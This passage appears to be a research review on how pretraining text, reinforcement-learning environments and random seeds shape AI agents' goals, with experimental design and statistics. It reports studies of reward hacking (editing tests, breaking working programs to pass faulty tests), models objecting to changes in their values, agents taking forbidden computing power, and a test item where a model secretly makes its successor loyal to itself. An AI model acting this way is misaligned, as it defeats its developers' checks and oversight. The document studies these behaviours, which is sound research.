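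The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and wrote the synthetic documents around these, with an average of about 2,800 documents per question in each set. They based the other 1,503 questions on textbooks and wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned action.

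| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. The evidence that negative stories make models worse is weaker, since adding more of them raised the misalignment score by six points on the article questions and left it unchanged on the textbook questions. Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may mean that it only slightly preferred the aligned actions.

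All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model picked the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI had done worse than the unfiltered model before post-training, but did better afterward.

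The four models were pretrained separately, and only once each because a full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. Tice and colleagues also trained branches that started from the unfiltered model and added the synthetic documents only near the end of pretraining. One branch was trained on an extra billion tokens, half of them from the documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, it picked the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Chance differences between whole pretraining runs therefore cannot explain most of the effect.

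Comparing ordinary corpora could miss such effects, because almost every large collection of web pages contains public discussion of AI. Discovering that discussion's influence requires adding or removing it.

But the questions measure how a model expects an AI assistant to act when someone describes a situation and offers two choices. The researchers note that their models were not capable enough for realistic tests with tools and long tasks, so the experiment measured expressed values rather than the goals models pursue when acting as agents.

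### What persisted after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's March 2026 post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same documents in a stronger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. Midtraining comes between the main part of pretraining and post-training. The researchers made three versions of one pretrained model. They trained one on about 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, while the third skipped this stage. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but without safety training, which might have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.

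| Type of test | Difference after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Questions from Tice and colleagues | The model with the well-behaved examples scored best and the one with the badly behaved examples worst, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study |
| Conversations, including tests of deception and harmful advice | The two models with added documents scored about the same on most tests, and at least as well as the model without them |
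| Tasks for agents, including coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating | No significant difference on average among the three models |

The effect persisted on questions that closely resembled the documents and mostly disappeared elsewhere. The model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one that had read about well-behaved AI on one test of concern for human well-being, but worse on a test of blackmail. The researchers suggest that documents about either kind of AI may make the topic of alignment more prominent to the model.

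OpenAI calls these early negative results, and each version of the model had only one run. The amount of added text may also have been too small. The post does not give the length of pretraining, but if the model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the added documents would make up only 0.0034% of them. In the refusal experiment with forks, the effect had almost vanished at 0.0125%. The synthetic documents in the late fork by Tice and colleagues made up about 0.09% of the text the model had been trained on.

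Reinforcement learning may also have affected the models more than the documents did. On every conversation test except blackmail, all three models became better aligned as this training continued, even though it rewarded only success at mathematics, coding and reasoning.

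## Common reinforcement-learning environments and common capabilities

Shared RL environments may move models in the same direction despite differences in their earlier training, as happened in OpenAI's midtraining experiment. Models that succeed in the same demanding environments probably also have similar capabilities, which could separately make them alike.

### When a reward determines the goal

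The coding agent in the earlier example could learn either to pass tests or to satisfy users. If some training tasks include a faulty test, an agent that tries to satisfy the user loses reward on those tasks, so training weakens that goal. Agents from unrelated base models lose reward on the same tasks, so they all move toward passing tests.

If no test is faulty, both goals earn the same reward, so which one an agent learns depends on its base model or on chance. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an early example from CoinRun, a game in which agents earn points for reaching a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level learned to go to the end, and could miss the coin when the researchers moved it. They became less likely to miss it as the researchers placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels, because going to the end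 no longer reliably earned the reward.

To separate these causes, a researcher can train several base models in several environments and repeat each combination with new RL seeds. In the invented results below, X1 and X2 are base models from separate pretraining runs on the same corpus. Each number is the share of test situations in which an agent breaks a working program to pass a faulty test.

| Agent | Reward favours passing tests | Ambiguous reward, base model decides | Ambiguous reward, chance decides |
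|---|---|---|---|
| X1, first RL seed | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| X1, second RL seed | 97% | 76% | 30% |
| X2, first RL seed | 93% | 30% | 34% |
| X2, second RL seed | 96% | 34% | 76% |

In the middle column of results, siblings agree and the two base models differ. In the last column, siblings differ as much as unrelated agents do, so the base model explains none of the variation. Adding a base model from a second corpus would show whether agents that share a corpus also share a goal.

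The first column does not prove that the environment caused the agreement, since all four agents might have preferred passing tests from the start. The researcher should measure this preference before reinforcement learning, and train other copies of X1 and X2 in an environment that rewards only satisfying the user. If those copies do not break programs, the original reward caused the first agents to break them.

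Two models trained in the same environment learn from different data, because each learns from its own attempts. Suppose one base model tries to edit the test file in 1% of attempts and another in 0.01%. In 1,000 attempts, the first will do so about ten times and the second probably not at all. If editing the file earns a reward, training can strengthen the habit in the first model, while the second may never discover it. A shared environment can therefore widen a small difference between base models.

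### Preferences that the reward leaves open

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied ambiguous rewards with small agents in mazes. Each agent earned a reward for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them on a second goal to produce another 96. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Training had never required a choice between two objects, so the reward did not determine which one the agents would choose.

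The agents still had fairly coherent preferences. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, much as other studies fit utilities to language models. In 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fit, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, which matches earlier findings about this type of network. Agents with the same architecture may therefore interpret an ambiguous reward the same way even if they share no trained weights.

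Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about any new features. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red diamond would tend to value red strongly and diamonds only weakly. Reversing the order of the goals could significantly change the final preferences. Two agents can therefore finish training in the same environment with different goals because their earlier training differed.

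Each of the 108 agents had a different training history, so comparing two agents cannot separate the effects of history from those of chance. But the patterns recurred across many agents, and Brown and Young also predicted preferences with good accuracy from training history alone, using a simple simulation of how an agent comes to value each feature, so chance probably played a limited part in these mazes.

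### 140 versions of one Minecraft agent

OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining) is an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players collect wood by hitting tree trunks. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, george_adams and Joseph (2024) made a villager, one of the game's computer-controlled characters, stand under some leaves. VPT killed the villager, apparently mistaking it for a trunk.

*MultiSTEVE-1s*, a paper at ICML 2026, presents 140 fine-tuned versions of VPT and over 1,000 checkpoints from their training. All the versions learned to follow instructions through the same procedure and settings, and only the randomness varied. They were similarly capable on tasks like those in training. But in one scenario, one version killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%.

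These two rates differ more than those of typical siblings, because the gap between the highest and lowest rates grows with the number of agents. If the rates of 20 agents followed a bell curve, a range of 45 percentage points would mean that two agents picked at random differ by about 14 points on average. Even that would be a large difference for models with the same base and training procedure.

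Some training runs differed only in the least significant bit of one initial weight, the smallest change the computer can store. Their agents behaved nearly as differently from one another as agents with entirely different random weights and data. Fixing most of the randomness is therefore not enough to make sibling agents alike.

The paper also examined VPT's attention heads, the components that select which earlier information the network uses. Several heads kept their roles after fine-tuning, but how strongly they responded to the same important video frame varied substantially between agents. Agents fine-tuned from the same model can therefore inherit the same components but use them differently.

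*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) examines how pretraining length affects this sensitivity. Longer pretraining seemed to make fine-tuning less stable in BERT and in image models with a similar architecture, while networks of an older type showed the opposite trend. This counts against Kirk's expectation that longer pretraining would make fine-tuning results more consistent.

All 140 agents come from one base model, so researchers cannot use them to measure how much the base model matters. Suppose VPT's descendants kill villagers 25% of the time on average, and a second agent is pretrained on the same videos with a new seed. If the second agent's descendants also averaged 25%, VPT's particular network would have no effect on the average rate, but if they averaged 2%, it would have a large effect. Without the second agent, researchers cannot tell whether the mistake comes from VPT's weights, its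 training videos or its architecture.

The suite also provides no direct evidence about RL environments, because the fine-tuning taught the agents to imitate recorded play rather than to earn rewards. It may not be evidence about goals either. If an agent attacks a villager because it mistakes the villager for a tree trunk, its goal may still be to collect wood. Two siblings could share that goal but differ in how well they recognise villagers.

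### One reinforcement-learning procedure on different base models

Experiments that apply the same reinforcement learning to different base models usually measure mathematical skill. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on the same problems. Most of its experiments replaced the usual reward for correct answers with a worse one. The table shows how much each reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

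| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, yet they produced almost three quarters of the full gain. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. The same environment therefore had very different effects on different base models.

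Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write computer code as part of its reasoning, even though it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, which were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

A later version of the paper explains how random rewards could strengthen an existing habit. The training algorithm stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a certain proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but the algorithm cuts off more of the increases for unlikely tokens, so tokens that were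 already likely gain an advantage.

Other researchers disagree about the cause. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen had probably seen the test problems during pretraining. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), cites as evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newer problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the gains to the model's strength, since a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

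Some of the improvement may not be a gain in reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests that the Qwen base model initially scored too low because it had not learned the expected conversation format. A version that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions gained little from the same reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

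These comparisons mix several possible causes, because Qwen, Llama and OLMo differ in weights, corpora, architecture and initial ability, and some of the models had already received other post-training. Shao and colleagues found that models in the same family responded similarly, and suggested that this was because they were trained on similar text. The two general Qwen models differ in size, so they come from separate pretraining runs, and their similar response fits this explanation better than shared weights. But they also share a developer and an architecture. The two OLMo models are less informative because one is a fine-tuned version of the other, so they share weights as well as a corpus.

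The same differences affect the limited evidence about reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. *Checking the Checkers* mentions an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to cheat, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A difference in reward hacking is closer to a difference in goals than a difference in mathematics scores is, but it could come from any of the same sources.

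### Learning from identical attempts

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these differences by comparing two checkpoints from the same training process for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The first came from the end of pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens. The second had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text.

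The researchers recorded answers from each checkpoint and assigned them random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, using the same rewards for both, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Initial accuracy | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
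| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers, so the quality of its own answers cannot fully explain its larger gains. Both checkpoints also gained more from the later checkpoint's answers. A base model can therefore affect the outcome of reinforcement learning both through the attempts it makes and through how it learns from them. A study of goals could use the same method to test whether two agents learn different goals because they tried different actions or because they responded differently to the same ones.

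The later checkpoint's gain depended on chance. Its best run on the earlier checkpoint's answers gained 66.5 points, but the mean gain was 4.5 points. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of more training, different text and higher initial ability.

### More capable models have more similar utilities

Unrelated models might also develop similar goals because they are similarly capable. Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utilities of their language models using cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists of numbers are proportional. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a question set used to measure capability, had more similar utilities. The researchers also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, and the spread of utilities within each group fell as scores rose.

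Models' fitted utilities look more alike as the models become more capable, and the suspected cause is pretraining on overlapping data. Measurement noise could also explain part of this trend. Weaker models choose less consistently, so their fitted utilities are less reliable and would look less alike even if the underlying preferences were equally similar at every level of capability. Correcting each comparison for reliability would show how much of the trend remains.

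The content of the utilities only partly supports the idea that capability itself leads to common goals. If more capable models valued power because it helps with almost any task, their preference for power should grow with capability. Mazeika and colleagues found a moderate preference for non-coercive power, but it did not grow with capability, and preference for coercive power fell. However, more capable models objected more to having their values changed, as the theory predicts. These are all stated preferences, and other experiments found that such preferences had little effect on how well models performed.

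### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar trend in mistakes. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models got wrong and measured how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

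In the larger collection, models agreed on 42% of these questions, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller one, called Helm, they agreed on 60%, compared with 33% by chance. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and they also tended to differ from human ratings in similar ways.

The researchers used regression to estimate how agreement varied with the models' characteristics. In the Helm data, sharing a developer added 2.2 percentage points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, expected agreement rose by 13.5 points (5.5 + 5.4 + 2.6). In the larger collection, the same increase in accuracy added 5.0 points, less than sharing a developer (6.6) or an architecture (7.6). The relative importance of capability therefore depends on the models and questions in the data.

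The regression probably also left out some connections between models. Two Helm models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, picked the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. The regression would treat them as models from different developers even if one was a copy of the other.

The paper also describes work by Goel and colleagues (2025), who used a measure that accounts for accuracy and the probability each model gives to every answer. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, both measures treat all wrong answers alike. But some wrong answers are nearly right, and strong models may pick the same one because it is the most plausible. Such agreement would result from shared competence rather than a shared origin.

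### Why capability and common data are hard to separate

More capable models are usually trained on more text, so their corpora tend to overlap more. If two developers each take a random 10% of all available text, about 10% of one corpus will also appear in the other, and if each takes 60%, about 60% will. The larger corpora would probably also produce more capable models, so similarity between models would rise with capability even if shared text were the only cause.

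Newer models are also more likely to have been trained on chatbot output or in similar RL environments, so comparing many public models cannot show whether their similarities come from capability or from one of these shared sources.

An experiment could vary capability and text separately by pretraining models of several sizes on each of two corpora with no documents in common, then giving all the models the same post-training. If the goals of models trained on different corpora become more alike as the models grow, overlapping documents cannot be the reason. If similarity rises only among models that share a corpus, the text matters. The two corpora could still contain different accounts of the same ideas, so this design would not completely isolate capability.

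### Matching models on capability

Comparing only models with similar test scores takes less work, but it leaves fewer usable pairs and can make the sample unrepresentative. If corpus X generally produces better models than corpus Y, matching will pair the weakest X models with the strongest Y models. Some of those models will have scored unusually high or low by chance, so the researcher should match them on one set of questions and check the match on another.

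Models with equal total scores can have different skills. One may be good at coding and weak at planning, while the reverse is true of another. A study of agents should therefore match models on the abilities its tests require.

Another option is to compare checkpoints at which two models have equal skill, for example a finished Y model and an earlier checkpoint of an X model. This avoids discarding whole models, but it requires public checkpoints, and the two models then also differ in that the earlier checkpoint has had less training.

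Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. They call the highest expected score a model can attain with a given amount and type of training its reachability. Two models with the same current skill can therefore differ greatly in reachability.

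Matching on pretraining loss has the same weakness. Only 2 of the 27 lowest-loss networks among Yang and Park's 278 were among the 15 that later generalised best. Training a poor network to imitate a good one's predictions did not improve its results after fine-tuning, but training it to copy the good one's internal representation of the cities did. Equal benchmark scores therefore do not guarantee that two base models will respond to an RL environment in the same way.

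### When statistical adjustment removes a real effect

Researchers can keep all their models by using regression to adjust for differences in capability. Whether this is appropriate depends on how capability is related to the goal. Suppose corpus X raises agents' average test score by 10 points compared with corpus Y, and each extra point makes an agent 1 percentage point more likely to take forbidden computing power because it notices more opportunities. Suppose also that stories in corpus X directly raise this probability by 5 percentage points.

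total effect of corpus X = 10 × 1 + 5 = 15 points

After adjusting for the test score, the researcher finds only the direct effect of 5 points, which is the right figure for the effect of the stories apart from their influence on ability. But a developer who switches from Y to X will see the full increase of 15 points. If the stories had no direct effect, the adjusted figure would be zero, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that changing the corpus makes no difference.

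Adjusting for ability can also distort the estimate of the direct effect. Suppose chance differences between pretraining runs affect both ability and the tendency to take resources. A Y model with the same test score as a typical X model must have had an unusually successful run to make up for its weaker corpus. If such runs also make models more likely to take resources, the adjusted comparison will underestimate the direct effect of corpus X. The researcher should therefore report the unadjusted effect first and treat the adjusted one as an estimate that depends on these assumptions.

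## Planning a study of agents' goals: runs, statistics and cost

Suppose a researcher wants to know why some agents take computing power they were told to leave alone. Corpus X contains many stories about AI systems that seek computing power. Corpus Y is the same except that ordinary stories replace these. The researcher pretrains four base models on each corpus, using a different random seed for each model.

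Each agent starts from one of eight base models and receives the same supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in one of two sets of environments. In set P, some tasks are impossible without extra computing power, so agents earn rewards after obtaining it in permitted ways. In set Q, the tasks are the same, but agents have enough computing power from the start. The researcher trains each base model twice on each set, which gives 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 agents. Every agent has its own post-training seed, so the seed differs within same-corpus pairs as well as between siblings.

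Each of the 32 agents then makes 20 attempts at each of 200 test situations, for a total of 128,000 attempts. The agents form 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs.

| Kind of pair | Same environment set | Different environment sets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Same-corpus pairs | 96 | 96 | 192 |
| Different-corpus pairs | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| All pairs | 240 | 256 | 496 |

The first column of numbers gives the run effect and the corpus effect for agents with the same post-training. The second shows whether those effects remain when the environments differ.

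### Why 496 pairs are not 496 observations

If one of the eight runs produces an unusual base model, its four agents affect 118 of the 496 pairs. Political scientists have the same problem when they study pairs of countries. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give the example of a change of leader, which can alter a country's relations with every other country. An analysis that treats the pairs as independent counts this one event many times.

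Treating pairs of agents as independent can make the standard error much too small, as an invented example shows. Suppose the similarity of two agents from different runs on one corpus is an average value, plus a deviation for each of the two runs, plus noise. The standard deviation is 0.03 for each run's deviation and 0.02 for the noise, so a single pair has a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.03² + 0.02²), or about 0.047. If all 192 same-corpus pairs were independent, the standard error of their mean would be 0.047 / √192, or about 0.003. But the mean contains only eight run deviations, so its standard error is about 0.03 / √2 = 0.021, about six times as large. Training more siblings would hardly reduce it, because that adds no new run deviations.

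*Dyadic Regression* (2019) explains that overly small standard errors lead to false positives. Grouping repeated observations of the same pair does not solve the problem, because different pairs that share a member can also be related. Japan's exports to the United States, for example, are related to its exports to Canada. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) sets out the usual assumption that two pairs may be correlated if they share a unit and are independent if they do not. In the plan, that unit has to be the pretraining run, because two pairs with no agent in common may still compare the same two trained networks.

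With eight runs, a test that shuffles the units' labels is a better choice than a formula that corrects for this dependence, because such formulas need many units. In simulations by Aronow and colleagues, their own correction was reliable with about 50 to 100 units. Simulations in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) found that a correction of this kind underestimated the true variance by a factor of about 1.8 to 2. A shuffling test instead had a false-positive rate of about 6% in the main condition and up to 8% in two others, against an intended 5%. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) describes another shuffling test, whose false-positive rate stayed below 5% in simulations where strong correlation pushed standard methods above 5%.

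### What each kind of resampling can support

Researchers often estimate uncertainty by resampling, which means recalculating a result from many altered versions of the data. Their choice of what to resample determines which sources of uncertainty the resulting interval covers.

| What the researcher resamples | Number in the plan | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Test situations | 200 | The same 32 agents in other situations of this kind |
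| Pretraining runs | 8 | Agents from new runs on corpora X and Y |
| Corpora | 2 | Agents trained on other corpora, but two are too few |

The width of an interval can depend considerably on whether it is calculated by varying the prompts or the base models. Chang and colleagues found a run effect of 0.088 between models with different safety data, and resampling the prompts gave an interval of 0.081 to 0.096. Leaving out one base model at a time gave a standard error of 0.014, which implies an interval more than three times as wide. That estimate is itself rough because there were only three base models.

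Leaving out one run at a time also suits the plan better than drawing runs at random with replacement, which can pick the same run twice. The calculation would then treat siblings as a same-corpus pair.

Resampling two corpora is useless, because half of the random draws would contain one corpus twice and have no different-corpus pairs. The researcher can still conclude that the added stories changed agents trained on this particular text, since X and Y differ only in those stories. The researcher would need more corpora to find out whether other stories, or the same stories in another corpus, would have a similar effect. Claims about environments are limited in the same way, because there are only two environment sets.

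### How many runs a significance test needs

The researcher can test the run effect without relying on a formula by taking the eight agents from one corpus and one environment set and hiding which run each came from. If sharing a run made no difference, the agents would be interchangeable, and the true sibling pairs would be no more alike on average than pairs formed by dividing the eight agents in any other way.

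The number of possible divisions is easy to count. The first agent has seven possible partners, the next unpaired agent has five, the next has three and the last two agents form a pair. That makes 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. For *R* runs with two siblings each, the number is:

(2*R* − 1)!! = (2*R* − 1) × (2*R* − 3) × … × 3 × 1

The researcher calculates the mean similarity for every division. The p-value is the share of divisions whose mean is at least as high as the true division's. Because the true division is included in that count, the p-value is always at least one divided by the number of divisions.

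| Runs on the corpus | Possible divisions | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/3, or 0.33 |
| 3 | 15 | 1/15, or 0.067 |
| 4 | 105 | 1/105, or 0.0095 |

A test within one corpus therefore needs at least four runs to reach a p-value below 0.05. Testing both corpora together multiplies their numbers of possible divisions, giving 225 with three runs per corpus and 11,025 with four. But a significant combined result shows only that the run matters in at least one corpus.

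The researcher must shuffle the agents and keep each agent's similarities attached to it. *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (2019) recommends the same approach for social networks, shuffling the values attached to people and keeping the connections fixed. The eight agents have 28 pairwise similarities, and there are 20,475 ways to pick four of these. A test that shuffled the similarities directly would count every choice and appear to allow a p-value as low as 1/20,475, even though most of the choices use some agent twice and so could not be a set of sibling pairs.

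A low p-value also does not mean that the study has enough runs. With two runs and ten siblings from each, there are 92,378 ways to divide the 20 agents into two groups of ten, so the test could give a tiny p-value. That result would show only that these two networks differ, not how much networks from separate runs usually differ.

The corpus effect needs its own test, which reassigns whole runs to corpora. Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. With three runs per corpus, there are only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1 and the result cannot be significant at 0.05.

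These tests assume that siblings share nothing relevant except their base model. If the researcher trains all the agents from one run on the same machines in the same week, siblings also share any effect of those machines. Chang and colleagues changed how their processors divided the work partway through post-training, then kept each of their main comparisons within one batch of models. It is safer to assign the 32 training jobs to machines and dates at random.

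### What the plan would cost

The ten 7-billion-parameter runs in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* provide a basis for an estimate. Each used 256 Nvidia A100 processors for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds:

256 × 50,000 × 4.3 / 3,600 ≈ 15,300 A100-hours

Eight runs would take about 122,000 A100-hours, or roughly $245,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Post-training costs extra. In the refusal study, each one-billion-parameter model needed about 30 hours on an H200, a newer and faster processor than the A100. If training time rises in proportion to model size, 32 models with 7 billion parameters would need about 6,700 H200-hours. This estimate excludes reinforcement learning, which could take much more processor time for long tasks.

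This estimate is probably too low for a study of capable agents, because those runs used only 210 billion tokens. On average, the finished models solved 4% of a set of school mathematics problems and 12% of a set of short programming problems, so they would rarely complete an agent's tasks. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on 3.9 trillion tokens. Eight runs of that length would take about 2.3 million A100-hours, or $4.5 million at the same price.

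| Version | New pretraining | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 7-billion-parameter runs, 210 billion tokens each | 122,000 A100-hours | Most long or difficult agent tasks |
| Eight one-billion-parameter runs | 6,000 H200-hours | Nearly all realistic agent tasks |
| Two DataDecide corpora, with a fourth run added to each | 1,500 H200-hours | Realistic agent tasks and corpora designed for the study |
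| PolyPythias | None | Realistic agent tasks and the corpus effect |
| One 7-billion-parameter run, forked into eight branches after 90% of training | 26,000 A100-hours | The run effect, the influence of earlier text and most difficult agent tasks |

Adding runs to DataDecide appears practical. Chang and colleagues rebuilt its training procedure and trained a 150-million-parameter model with a new seed. The model's final loss was 0.05 standard deviations from the mean of the released runs, and its benchmark average was 0.53 standard deviations from their mean.

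Forks, which branch from a single training run, greatly understate how much separate runs differ, although they cost little. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training on three separate sets of text, and the average benchmark scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight complete runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when only the initial weights changed. Forks of one run therefore count as a single unit in any claim about runs.

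Spending a fixed budget on fewer, more capable models can leave too few runs to detect a run effect. With two runs per corpus and two siblings per run in an environment set, the smallest possible p-value for the run effect would be 1/9, even with both corpora combined. It would be better to run the whole design on DataDecide first, using simple tasks that small models can learn, and then pay for eight larger runs if the measures work.

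The budget must also cover checks and failed jobs. The main set of models in the refusal study took 4,970 H200-hours, while the whole project took 11,397.

### What to decide before seeing the results

The researcher should choose the measures first, because every later decision depends on them. This means naming one main measure of how often agents take computing power and one main comparison of profiles, and fixing the situations, the number of attempts and the method of scoring. Measures with many possible values work better than pass or fail. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* reports that, for a set of programming problems, the mean was 6.8 times the standard deviation across seeds with answers scored as right or wrong, and 124 times with the probability of the correct answer as the score. For an agent, the equivalent could be the probability it gives to the forbidden action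 when it chooses. Shortening the test to save money is risky. On one benchmark with about 10,000 questions, scoring the models on a selected 100 raised the standard deviation across seeds from 0.21 to 2.06 percentage points.

The researcher needs a rule for excluding runs. The limit of two standard deviations that van der Wal and colleagues used to find outliers in PolyPythias can't work with four runs, because no value in a sample of *n* can be more than (*n* − 1) / √*n* sample standard deviations from the mean. That maximum is 1.5 for four runs and about 2.8 for ten. The researcher could instead exclude any run whose loss spikes during pretraining, which would catch the same two outliers and doesn't depend on anything the agents do. The researcher also needs a plan for replacing excluded runs, because losing one of four raises the smallest possible p-value within that corpus from 0.0095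 to 0.067.

The third decision is how to match agents on capability, including how close two agents must be and what to do if too few qualify. The unadjusted comparison should remain the main result unless the researcher gives a reason in advance to replace it.

Finally, the researcher should set the smallest difference that would matter and check that the study could detect it. For the average rate of a behaviour, the standard error of one corpus's mean is:

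standard error = √(*V*ᵣ / *R* + *V*ₛ / (*R* × *S*))

*V*ᵣ is the variance between runs, *V*ₛ the variance between post-training seeds, *R* the number of runs and *S* the number of seeds per run. Extra runs reduce the standard error more than extra seeds do. In the refusal study, going from one run to three lowered it from 3.4 percentage points to 2, while four seeds on a single run lowered it only to 2.9. Chang and colleagues estimate that lowering it to 1 point would take 12 runs.

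If agents varied as much as those models did, four runs with two seeds would give a standard error of about 1.5 points for each corpus. The true difference between the corpora would then have to be about 7 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Two corpora picked at random from the refusal study differ by about 4 points on average, so a study of this size would usually miss such a difference. This is a good reason to deliberately choose corpora that differ greatly.

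The smallest important difference also determines how to interpret the interval over runs. The effect is large enough to matter if the whole interval lies above that difference, and too small to matter if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes that difference, the study is inconclusive, and a p-value above 0.05 does not justify reporting "no effect".

Recording these decisions does not guarantee that they are good. Chang and colleagues required their rebuilt pretraining to match the original's held-out error to within 1%, and it missed by up to 4.7%. When they repeated their own run with the same seed, the two runs differed by at least as much, so the limit was stricter than the randomness of training allowed. Their recorded method of grouping jailbreak templates also inflated, by construction, how often two similarly effective templates reversed order between runs. It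 gave 58.5%, while a fairer grouping gave 43.4%. A study of goals should follow their example in publishing both figures and listing the analyses they chose after seeing the data and the rules they changed.

### Signs that a finished study has failed

A study can follow its plan exactly and still say little about goals. The researcher should check for the following signs before interpreting any of the three contrasts:

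- **Siblings are no more alike than noise would make them.** If siblings from the same environment set have nearly unrelated profiles, a run effect of zero is uninformative. Measuring one agent twice is not a sufficient check, since it leaves out variation from training. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed produced roughly twice as much variance as the usual sampling error.
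- **One run drives the result.** Each run appears in half of its corpus's same-corpus pairs. If the run effect is 0.12 with all eight runs and 0.02 without one of them, the study has found an unusual run.
- **The measure has reached a ceiling or a floor.** Chang and colleagues required every model's average to lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and its reliability to be at least 0.7. All 36 models in their comparison of sizes passed, but the scores of the 150-million-parameter models still varied only about a third as much between prompts as those of the one-billion-parameter models. The researcher should therefore check the spread as well as the average.
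- **The format hides a difference.** The 7-billion-parameter models scored 25.9% on MMLU when they had to choose a letter, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, the same models scored 37.5%.
- **The test misses a known goal.** The researcher can train a few extra agents with a reward for taking computing power, whether or not a task requires it. If the test cannot distinguish them from the others, it probably can't detect weaker goals either.
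- **The corpus effect follows ability.** If it disappears among agents of similar ability, the study may have measured skill instead of goals.
- **The siblings share more than a base model.** A run effect that appears only among agents trained on the same machines, or only with one automated judge, may have nothing to do with pretraining.
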